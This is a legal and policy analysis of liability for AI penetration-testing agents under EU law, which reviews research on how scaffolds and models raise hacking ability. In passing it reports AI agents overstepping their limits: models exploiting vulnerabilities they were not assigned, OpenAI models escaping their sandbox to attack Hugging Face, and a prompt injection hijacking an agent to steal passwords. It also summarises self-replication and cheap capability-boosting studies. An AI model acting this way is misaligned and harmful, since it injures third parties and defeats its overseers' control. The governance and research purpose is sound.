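The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains a recklessness standard. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) says this could expose a company to liability if it deliberately disables an AI's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But the standard applies to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. Law professor Ryan Calo, in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

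A civil claim for negligence is more promising. Calo expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such accidents have begun to happen. There was some warning even before July. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites a May paper on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but only 120 counted, because it captured the other 90 through vulnerabilities it wasn't assigned. Using an unassigned vulnerability is less serious than attacking the wrong company, but it shows that agents may not stay within their assignment.

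Civil claims also depend on a victim who notices the attack and wants to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that in September he suggested existing cyber law might be enough if authorities enforced and adapted it. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not detected the intrusion. Anthropic found it by reviewing its own test transcripts, which is good evidence for requiring deployers to keep and review logs.

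A preventive duty would help most with this kind of deployer. A limit on Ferret's targets could have kept it out of the delivery company's system, and a supervisor could have stopped it on Friday night. A regulator could fine the retailer for having neither, without proving that anyone intended a crime. The retailer has money to lose and nothing to gain from the break-in, so the threat of a fine or damages should persuade it to take these precautions. But the precautions might still fail against a very capable agent. OpenAI's models got out through an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, and an ordinary retailer would be unlikely to find such a flaw first.

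### A hostile state group

Finally, if a foreign intelligence service downloads the free version of Ferret, connects it to an open-weight model and attacks a French ministry, its hackers commit the same offences as any other intruder. Article 12 of the Directive gives France jurisdiction because the target is on its territory, wherever the hackers are.

France would still have to catch the hackers. The government that ordered the attack is unlikely to hand them over and may reward them for succeeding. The company-liability rule in Article 10 does not help, because the Directive's definition of a "legal person" excludes states and public bodies exercising state authority. Criminal charges can make travel risky for the hackers they name, but they do little to deter someone who never planned to leave the country.

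A duty to check permission would not directly affect a group that knows it has no permission. The group can invent a contract if a form requires one. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to be doing defensive testing.

The duty could make one kind of attack harder, though. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that malicious actors can also hijack agents that other people run. In one case, attackers hid instructions in a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. If the Hamburg retailer gave Ferret few passwords and a short list of targets, a state group that hijacked it could steal less and reach fewer targets. Those limits would not affect an agent that the group runs on its own machines.

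## The case for dividing the duty according to control

The model developer, the scaffold builder and the deployer can each prevent something that the other two cannot. Ferret's American model supplier can cut off a suspicious account, the Lyon company can build in limits on what Ferret attacks, and the Rotterdam bank can check who owns each machine before a test. Supporters of a divided duty would make each responsible for what it controls. But an agent's hacking ability comes from the parts working together, and usually nobody controls all of them.

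### Four principles applied to Ferret

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), an article in the law journal SCRIPTed, proposes four principles for dividing duties. Under the principle of control, whoever has more influence over the AI's design or operation has more responsibility. Under foreseeability, the duty falls on whoever can reasonably expect the harm and prevent it. Under benefit, those who gain from AI bear a matching share of the burden, much as a polluter pays for the clean-up. Under capability, the division takes into account who has the expertise, money and technical access to do the work.

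Teichmann writes about general-purpose AI as a whole. For Ferret, the principles point roughly like this:

| Principle | Commercial Ferret, hosted model | Free Ferret, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer over the model and the account, the Lyon company over tools and limits, the bank over targets | The tester in Vienna, because nobody else can change or stop a downloaded copy |
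| Foreseeability | Mainly the Lyon company, which sells a hacking tool. The bank knows which of its machines are fragile | The volunteers who wrote Ferret and, less precisely, the model developer |
| Benefit | The developer and the company earn money, and the bank gets a cheaper test | The tester, who charges for the work. The volunteers earn nothing |
| Capability | The developer for testing the model, the bank for stopping a run that goes wrong | The model developer, if it is a large company, and the tester for stopping a run |

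Dividing the duty is fairly easy in the commercial case, because each party can take the tasks that suit it. Teichmann divides responsibility for the accuracy and security of a high-risk system in much this way. The developer trains a sound model and discloses its limits, the builder checks it for the particular use, and the deployer monitors it.

The principles conflict in the free version. The volunteers could foresee hacking better than anyone, but they earn nothing from Ferret and have no money for serious testing. The open-weight model's developer may have money and expertise, and Teichmann lists malware among the dangers that developers can foresee. But the developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

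Teichmann thinks it impractical to hold developers to some duties once they have given up control, and says the burden then shifts to whoever deploys the model. That result is doubtful for hacking, because that person may be a criminal. The developer also had full control until it published the parameters, and could have tested the model or held it back. If duties depended only on control after release, developers would benefit from giving control away.

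Teichmann does not rank the four principles. For unclear cases, the article suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix the problem. This works when the fault lies in one part, such as a model that too readily writes malware, but less well if Ferret needs both the model's planning ability and the scaffold's stored passwords to cross a network.

The benefit principle is probably a better guide to who should pay for prevention than to who should carry it out. A developer that earns money every time Ferret calls its model could help pay for tests that the Lyon company runs.

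### Two schemes for the value chain

The value chain is the series of organisations between the training of a model and its final use. The Future Society, the non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, presents its scheme in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. The paper argues that effective governance requires action from everyone along the chain, including both model and system providers. For an ordinary penetration-testing agent, this is more a proposal than a description of the law, because the AI Act requires little of the Lyon company.

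The other scheme concerns systems that change after release. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines when such a change makes whoever carried it out the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Schnurr sorts the relevant changes into four layers:

- the model, for example through further training;
- the system, for example through new tools, agent scaffolding or instructions that unlock new abilities;
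- the safeguards, such as filters;
- the organisation, such as who oversees the system.

The second layer matters most for cyber agents. The Commission's numerical indicator for modified *models* doesn't account for scaffolding, but Schnurr counts scaffolding among the changes that may alter a *system's* risks. If legislators applied the high-risk rules to hacking agents, a builder who gave Ferret a better planner might have to reassess it. Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change. These checks would suit a scaffold whose builder improves it every week, although Schnurr warns that they would add to the compliance burden.

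The scheme has a gap for agents. It compares a changed system with the version its provider originally assessed, but a general-purpose agent may never have had such an assessment. An agent may also take up a high-risk task that no one chose for it. Schnurr does not say who is responsible in such cases and asks the AI Office for guidance.

### What each party has to tell the others

A divided duty works only if each party knows enough about the parts it did not make. The Lyon company needs to know how well the model can hack, what scaffold the developer used to measure this, and which attacks the model will carry out without refusing. The developer needs to know whether Ferret's new planner lets it take over networks that it previously could not. The bank needs warnings about known faults, and the other two need to hear from the bank if it finds a new one.

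The AI Act does more to send information down the supply chain than up it. Article 53 already requires model developers to inform builders, and the amended Article 25 would entitle the Lyon company to further help if Ferret were high-risk. The text Parliament adopted in June 2026, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explicitly adds AI models to the supplies that need a written agreement. In the other direction, Schnurr finds no apparent duty on someone who modifies a system to inform its original provider.

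Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes two ways to organise the exchange. Every supplier can deal directly with the maker of the final system, or each company can pass information to the next one in the chain. Schnurr prefers the second, because it uses existing contracts and because the final maker may not know who all its suppliers are. If the Lyon company reached its model through a cloud platform, for example, it would send its questions to the platform, which would pass them to the developer. CERRE (2025) argues that such platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information, although the AI Act barely addresses them.

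Relying on contracts has a serious weakness when tools are free. The volunteers have no contract with the Vienna tester, and neither the volunteers nor the tester have a contract with the open-weight model's developer beyond a public licence. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so probably none of them would owe the others anything.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. If the same applied to hacking, every model developer could forbid hacking in its terms and stop answering builders' questions. Schnurr would not allow this for a supplier under contract that markets its product for the forbidden use, or that knows about the use and accepts it. For hacking, that exception would have to be strict. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE project, and suppliers like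 them would gain from narrow duties. Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, is solely responsible for the papers' content.

Some of the information is also dangerous. A detailed list of the defences that a model can defeat would help an attacker as much as it would help the Lyon company. Schnurr proposes publishing general facts, sharing sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive, such as security vulnerabilities, to a regulator or trusted third party. Article 25(4) does not itself provide a legal basis for this last kind of disclosure.

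Secrecy can also limit what the company building the system tells the model's developer. In the third version of Ferret, the American developer sells its own penetration-testing agent, so the Lyon company would have good reason not to show a competitor how its planner works. It could report its test results without handing over the code, but the developer would then learn about the danger and not much about its cause.

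Teichmann and Schnurr expect different amounts of monitoring from developers. Teichmann wants developers of systemic-risk models to track significant uses of their models so that they can issue warnings, much like product recalls. Standard contract clauses would require developers to report newly discovered risks and help fix them. Schnurr thinks a provider serving many customers through an API may be unable to monitor everything those customers build. Listing only the major hacking agents built on a hosted model seems manageable, and Anthropic already produces something like this list by separately approving products built on Mythos. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a warning but would not know which users needed it.

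### The problem of many hands

Suppose the American developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into single machines but loses track of longer attacks. The Lyon company checks that Ferret's new memory works and that Ferret still stays within its target list. The bank gets written permission and puts someone on call. All three have done their duty. But the new memory lets the model keep track of longer attacks, so Ferret can now take over an entire network, and nobody has tested it for that ability.

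The main objection to dividing the duty is the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm and none of them is clearly responsible for the whole. Each party can truthfully report that its own part passed its checks, and the division gives each a reason not to check the rest.

Schnurr describes a similar case in a hypothetical hospital with AI systems from four vendors. One system scores patients' risk before surgery. Others use the scores to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set how readily an alarm sounds. The first vendor then improves its system for elderly patients. There may be nothing wrong with the update itself, but the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system can get worse although nobody has changed it. Ferret would be in the same position if the developer replaced its hosted model with a better one.

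Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Code of Practice recognises risks that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. But the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce these risks or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

The problem arises mostly when different companies control parts of the system. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* distinguishes agents that work together under one provider's control from those that interact across organisations, and concentrates on the latter. The Lyon company owns Ferret's planner and executors, so it can test them together at any time. It cannot do the same with a model that changes on someone else's server unless the developer announces the change in advance.

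Supporters of dividing the duty can fairly say that giving it all to one party would not remove the problem. If only the developer were responsible, it would still not have seen Ferret's new memory. But a party with the whole duty would at least know that the gap was its responsibility.

### Who answers for the combination

One reply is to keep the division but name a default duty-holder, who must deal with any danger that the rules do not assign to someone else. The developer is the obvious candidate if capability matters most, and the builder if knowledge of the finished product matters more. A default makes enforcement simpler because the regulator knows whom to ask. It also gives the default party a strong reason to demand information from the others. However, the others may treat anything difficult as the default party's job.

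Legislators could instead make the parties jointly responsible for assessing the whole agent, so that a regulator could act against any of them. This would stop the developer and the Lyon company from simply blaming each other. But joint responsibility is better suited to compensation, which either company could pay in full, than to testing the whole agent, which requires access to both companies' parts. Legislators would still have to specify who runs the tests and who must cooperate. That would divide the work again, although the companies would share the penalty for leaving something out.

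The third possibility is a duty on whoever makes the final combination, since that person is often the only one who can test the complete agent. The duty would fall on the Lyon company for the commercial version and on the tester in Vienna for the free version. It would also fall on anyone who later changed the agent. If the bank connected Ferret to its password store, for example, the bank would have made a new combination and would have to consider what Ferret could do with the passwords.

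This deals with the many-hands problem most directly, but it has two weak points. First, the last person to add something may be the least able to assess the result. A self-employed tester cannot run the evaluations a large developer can, and an attacker who makes the final combination will not run any. Second, the combination may keep changing while the agent works. Schnurr points out that an agent may connect to an outside service only when it needs it, and that its owner may not know what system the service has become part of. If Ferret downloads a new exploit tool halfway through a test, its builder could not have tested that exact combination beforehand, but could still have decided whether to let Ferret download tools.

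For commercial agents, a duty on the final combiner seems workable if the model developer must also supply test results and give notice of changes. The duty is much less useful for free agents, because anyone may be the final combiner.

### How product liability handles components

EU law already addresses the same problem for compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

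Member states must first write these rules into national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and eight other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. Its recitals class the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so the Lyon company would be Ferret's manufacturer. The hosted model is probably a component, because the definition of a component includes a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions.

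Under Article 8, the Lyon company is liable even if the defect lies in a component it built in. The component's maker can also be liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. A victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then settle their shares between themselves. The American developer would have a defence if it could prove that the fault lay in Ferret's design. The rules combine joint liability with a duty on the company that assembles the final product, and the victim does not have to work out which company is more to blame.

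The Directive also reaches people who modify products. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
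- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on computing power. A company that removed Ferret's target limits and sold the result would probably meet both, even though it had not trained a model.

Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so the volunteers would not be liable. The Lyon company would be liable for their mistakes if it built their code into a commercial product. The Vienna tester may be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and using it on paid jobs is a commercial activity.

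### What a hacked company could claim

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain losses. If a defect in Ferret caused the harm, the results would be roughly these:

| Loss | Claim under the Directive |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers an injury because a hospital system stops working | The patient can claim |
| Someone loses family photographs from a home computer | They can claim, unless they can restore the files at no cost |
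| A self-employed designer loses a laptop used for both work and private life, with client files on it | The designer can claim for the laptop but not for the client files |
| A delivery company loses a weekend's business | No claim |
| A customer's address leaks | No claim for the leak alone, though data protection law may help |

A hacked company therefore cannot use the Directive to recover its own losses. It can still bring claims under national law, such as negligence or breach of contract. An insurer that has compensated an injured patient may be able to take over the patient's claim.

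Even a person with the right kind of loss has to prove a defect. The test is whether the product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Under the recitals, this includes some misuse, such as mistakes by an inattentive operator, but a deliberate attack is much harder to include. If a criminal aims Ferret at a hospital and it works as designed, an injured patient would struggle to show that Ferret was defective. The claim is stronger if Ferret attacks systems outside its target list, because a manufacturer that gives its product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. An outsider's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the Lyon company would owe just as much if a hacker had exploited a defect in Ferret.

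Several rules help victims who cannot examine how the product works. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Dutch bills keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The test is objective, so if the American developer knew that its model became much more dangerous with a good memory and never told the Lyon company, the company could not use its own ignorance as a defence.

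That gives builders a reason to ask questions before they release an agent. For hacking, the reason is weaker than it looks, because businesses often bear the losses from a break-in, and the Directive does not cover those losses.

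## How much the scaffold adds, and whether testing can predict it

Each proposal for placing the duty assumes something about where a hacking agent's ability comes from. If nearly all of it comes from the model, the developer can find most of the danger before release. If a good scaffold can make a fairly harmless model dangerous, the developer's tests may miss the danger, and the case for a duty on the builder is stronger. Several teams have partly measured how much the model and the scaffold each contribute by changing one or both and counting successful attacks.

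### One model in different scaffolds

The clearest evidence that scaffolds matter comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), which used 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The attacker had to copy important data out of the network or take full control of important machines, which usually required breaking into several other machines first.

Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, attacked each of the 40 networks. In the plain agent, the model typed its own commands, using a prompt the team had written with an expert at a leading AI company. The other agent used the team's scaffold, Incalmo. Each agent had five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network, and the team counted a network as a success if the agent reached at least one important target in any attempt. The plain agent succeeded in 3 networks and the Incalmo agent in 37.

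Incalmo has the model select from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing commands. Ordinary code then carries out the selected task using a library of known exploits. Other parts of the scaffold record what the agent has found and compute possible routes to the target.

The team then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. They tested ten models on ten of the networks. Without the five broad tasks, the agent failed in every network with every model, even though it could still use 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file. When the model could no longer consult the records and routes, it succeeded in one to five fewer networks. In a test on three networks, the team replaced all the coded task programs with copies of Sonnet 3.5, and the agent failed in all three.

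Much of Incalmo's hacking skill is therefore in code that its builders wrote. ARTEMIS, the scaffold in the university penetration test, mostly organised the model's existing knowledge. This difference matters for a builder's duty because someone who adds a library of exploits adds knowledge that the model's developer may never have tested.

The result is limited because the same team designed the scaffold and the networks, which contained only known vulnerabilities and had no defenders. The definition of success was also generous, and Incalmo reached every important target in only 9 of the 40 networks. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, considers networks like these too small, simple and static to support conclusions about large real companies. But these limits applied to both agents, so they don't explain why one succeeded in 34 more networks than the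 other.

Similar differences appear outside hacking. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile software tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% with one coding scaffold and 12% with another. They also cite research in which changing the scaffold affected scores more than changing the model did, and reversed the ranking of models.

### What an attacker can add for $36

Incalmo took about 8,000 lines of code. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led team (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an attacker could improve an agent with almost no money and no outside help. They started with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model in an existing scaffold and tested it mainly on 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt.

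The attacker's budget was eight hours on one H100, a chip used in AI data centres, which cost less than $36. The team tried five ways to spend it:

| Method | What the attacker does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Restarts the puzzle and tries again | Only the number of tries |
| Longer attempts | Lets the agent take more steps before it must stop | A scaffold setting |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its failed attempt and add to its own instructions | The prompt |
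| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the scaffold's sequence of steps, and keeps the version that does best on practice puzzles | The scaffold |
| Self-training | Trains the model further on its own successful attempts | The model |

Prompt refinement was the most effective method, raising the agent's success rate from 58% to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Self-training needed only 33 successful attempts to improve the model on new puzzles, but longer training made the model's answers less varied, and repeated tries helped less. Only self-training uses training computation, and eight hours on one chip is far below the Commission's indicator for becoming a model provider.

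Repeated attempts are powerful for a simple mathematical reason. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The real gain from retrying is smaller, because an agent often fails a hard puzzle for the same reason each time.

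The attacker must also be able to start again after a failed attempt. Someone searching for flaws in downloaded software can attack a private copy as often as they like, but a bank's login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations. Easy retries would help a Ferret user a great deal when looking for flaws in copied software, but less when attacking a live network with working alarms.

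The puzzles were easy and the model is now old, so the 81% is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The result still shows that a score from one set-up can be far below what a person can get from the same model for $36.

### Different models in one scaffold

Changing the model can make just as large a difference. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server, find its passwords and install a working copy of an AI model there. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered a request.

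The team tested three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the same simple scaffold, which gave the model a command line and approved every command automatically. These models could not copy themselves, because their parameters are secret, so they installed an open-weight model. The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column counts those runs as failures:

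| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0 of 127 (0%) |
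| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months with no improvement to the scaffold. If a company like Ferret's builder in Lyon had owned the scaffold, its product would have become far more dangerous through a change of supplier settings.

Only part of this is hacking ability. All the models broke into the server fairly often, but differed more in whether they could then move a very large set of files and get the copy running. The servers were also easy targets, each with one known type of flaw and no further defences.

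The open-weight results are harder to compare with the others. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, the same as GPT-5.4, but it ran in a different scaffold, which passed the copying job to a second agent. It's unclear how much that agent contributed to the 33%. Two other Qwen models are easier to compare because they were the same size and ran in the same scaffold. The older one took full control of the server in 36% of its runs and the newer one in 81%, though the newer one completed the whole task in only 4 of 31 runs.

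*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a similar gap between models on eight networks from MHBench, the Incalmo team's benchmark. At least one of the eight was smaller than any network in the Incalmo study. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags in sessions of up to an hour without defenders. The other model in the comparison could not sustain an attack.

### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

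Happe and Cito, who wrote Cochise, report that in research on AI penetration testing, simple scaffolds with more capable models gradually replaced the complex early ones. They expect a given task to need less and less scaffolding. If they are right, a developer that tests its model in a simple loop will see most of what a builder could get from it. That would strengthen the case for placing the duty on the developer.

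Their own experiment is consistent with this. They ran Cochise five times each with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 against Game of Active Directory, a practice network with three domains (groups of Windows machines administered together). Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three of its five runs. Claude captured about 38 accounts an hour and Gemini about 16, but Claude cost roughly twelve times as much per hour.

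Cochise did well, but the experiment didn't compare it with a more complex scaffold, so its results can't show that complexity no longer helps. Five runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent succeeds in three of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

In a pilot with an even simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, the agent broke into the network but did not go on to take it over in stages. This suggests that Cochise's planner helped, though Happe and Cito point out that the pilot tested only one pairing of model and scaffold. They also accept that scaffolds still help smaller models, citing Incalmo as evidence.

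The two studies are consistent if scaffolds matter most when a task is slightly too hard for the model alone. Incalmo gave 2025 models a way to keep track of a long attack, which newer models do better without help. By mid-2026, several models could complete AISI's range "The Last Ones". The 34-network advantage that Incalmo gave Sonnet 4 would therefore probably be smaller with a current model. The same scaffold might still help on harder networks that have human defenders and fewer flaws.

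An attacker who has to use an open-weight model, to avoid being banned by the developer, therefore has more to gain from a good scaffold, which can make up for the weaker model. An attacker with access to the best model may need only a short loop.

### AISLE's small models

Fort goes further in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with a system that can use models from many developers. AISLE has a commercial interest in persuading customers that such a system matters more than access to Claude Mythos.

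In April 2026, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do and gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. A flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

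Fort gave the models a lot of help. They received the vulnerable function, so they did not have to find it among thousands of others. Fort also told them where its data came from and often gave hints about what to consider. When Fort asked how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, the prompt also listed the defences the system lacked. The models had no tools and did not build a working attack. None proposed splitting an attack that was too long into 15 separate messages, as Mythos did, although some proposed other solutions, which Fort did not test.

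Fort acknowledges most of this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort tested six models three times each on the fixed code, and 12 of the 18 answers were wrong.

False alarms matter much more in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the safe ones would produce more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate may be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like broken code than a repaired function does. Fort reasonably replies that the surrounding system has to filter out such mistakes, but the experiment did not include such a system. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task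 to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in the haystack.

The test provides little evidence about how much a scaffold adds, because it compares models on one step of the work after a person has done the earlier steps by hand. It does show that this step no longer needs a leading model.

AISLE's later work is more convincing. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. With the 3.6-billion-parameter model, the scanner found the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so the new bugs that the scanner found and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed are better evidence. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) also credits AISLE with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring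 data.

These results make it quite likely that a good scaffold can turn cheap models into useful bug finders, but they don't show a cheap model taking over a network.

### Why the credit cannot simply be divided

It is tempting to settle the argument by working out what share of an agent's ability comes from each part. An invented example shows why this fails. Two models attempt the same attack, first in a bare loop that only runs their commands and then in a full scaffold:

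| | Bare loop | Full scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Strong model | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 8 points | 48 points | |

The same scaffold adds 10 points in one case and 50 in the other, so it has no single contribution. The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

50 − 10 = 40 points

If the two improvements added up, the best agent would succeed 20% of the time (2 + 8 + 10). It succeeds 60% of the time, and the other 40 points appear only when the strong model and the scaffold are used together.

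Each company could claim most of the improvement or attribute most of it to the other. Removing the scaffold from the best agent lowers its score by 50 points, and replacing its model with the weak one lowers it by 48. Those losses add up to 98 points, although the total improvement, from 2% to 60%, is only 58, because 40 points depend on having both the scaffold and the stronger model and are counted twice. One could instead average what each part adds when it is introduced first and when it is introduced second, which gives the scaffold 30 points and the model 28. These add up to 58 because the method splits the 40 shared points equally, but a regulator couldn't use that split to determine which company could have prevented the harm.

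Whether the scaffold adds more to the stronger model also depends on the measure. It multiplies both models' success rates by six, so its relative effect is the same. But the harm to victims depends on the number of break-ins, and in 1,000 attempts the scaffold adds 100 with the weak model and 500 with the strong one.

Real agents may follow a different pattern. In the Incalmo study, ten models of different sizes each succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks when they had the scaffold. The scaffold seems to have made up for some of the ability that weaker models lacked, so it may have helped them more than the stronger ones. The study can't confirm this because its main comparison didn't test small models without the scaffold.

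My example therefore should not serve as a rule for predicting real agents. A library of ready-made exploits might help a weak model most, while a better memory might help a strong model that already knows the exploits. A developer has to test the combinations it can foresee, since testing the parts separately may overestimate or underestimate what they can do together.

### What the Code asks developers to test

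Elicitation means testing a model with good tools, prompts and scaffolds so that its full ability shows. If testers do this badly, they may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The EU Code of Practice addresses this problem directly.

The Code text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Under its second recital, their risk assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the "other software into which the model may be integrated". The recital also mentions the system's architecture and the computing power available when the model runs. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't test a model only as a chatbot if it can reasonably foresee people using the model in hacking agents.

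Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected abilities. Appendix 3.2 then sets two minimum standards for elicitation:

- The developer must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its risk scenarios.
- It must match the model's expected use, for example with an equivalent scaffold or tools. This covers systems that are planned or considered for the model. It also covers systems that people already build on similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use.

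HexStrike AI and Incalmo are public, so a developer would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee scaffolds like them. The second standard may not cover the Lyon company's private improvements to Ferret if the American developer doesn't know about them. The first standard might, because an attacker could build something similar.

How thoroughly the developer needs to test scaffolds therefore depends largely on which attackers it includes. For a petty criminal with $36, it should at least try the methods from the Princeton study. For a state group with months to prepare, it needs a team of skilled engineers to build the best scaffold they can. The Code lets the developer choose appropriate scenarios but always requires it to assess cyber offence.

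As a practical minimum, Wei and colleagues suggest increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. Their comparison of earlier tests shows why this is useful. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts when testing o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither tried refining the prompt or the workflow in those tests.

Appendix 3.4 also requires test teams to have enough time, computing power and engineering support, including help fixing bugs and refusals that make scores too low. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most systemic risks. Outsiders will have much longer to improve their scaffolds after release. Appendix 3.5 usually requires independent evaluators too, which should help if they bring methods the developer had not considered.

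### Safety margins and later monitoring

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, and to decide which level of risk is acceptable. Since no test can cover every future scaffold, it also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the test, tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

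The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer decides that a 30% success rate on some attack would be unacceptable. It tests the example's strong model in a bare loop, finds a 10% success rate and concludes that a margin of 20 points is enough. With the full scaffold, the model succeeds 60% of the time. If the developer had known that the scaffold added only 10 points to an older, weaker model, it would have been more confident in the wrong conclusion.

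A better approach would be to base the margin on how much previous models improved after release. If outsiders had typically doubled a model's success rate within six months, the developer could assume they would do so again. That rule would still underestimate the occasional scaffold that adds much more, so the worst past errors matter as well as the average.

The Code also requires the developer to explain its assumptions in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Under Measures 7.2 and 7.3, the report must cover how the developer expects people to build the model into systems and the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. For a hacking risk, one such condition could be a public scaffold that lets the model keep track of an attack across 20 machines.

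Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model after release, for example by watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and by supporting outside research. A developer that supplies its own agents built on the model must also monitor the model inside them. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report if new tools, more computing power or new uses materially undermine its safety argument. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months anyway.

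This should work reasonably well for a popular public scaffold such as HexStrike AI, which a developer can download and test. It works less well for a private one like Ferret's, which the developer may never see. It also works badly for open-weight models, because the developer may discover the danger only after thousands of people have copied the model.

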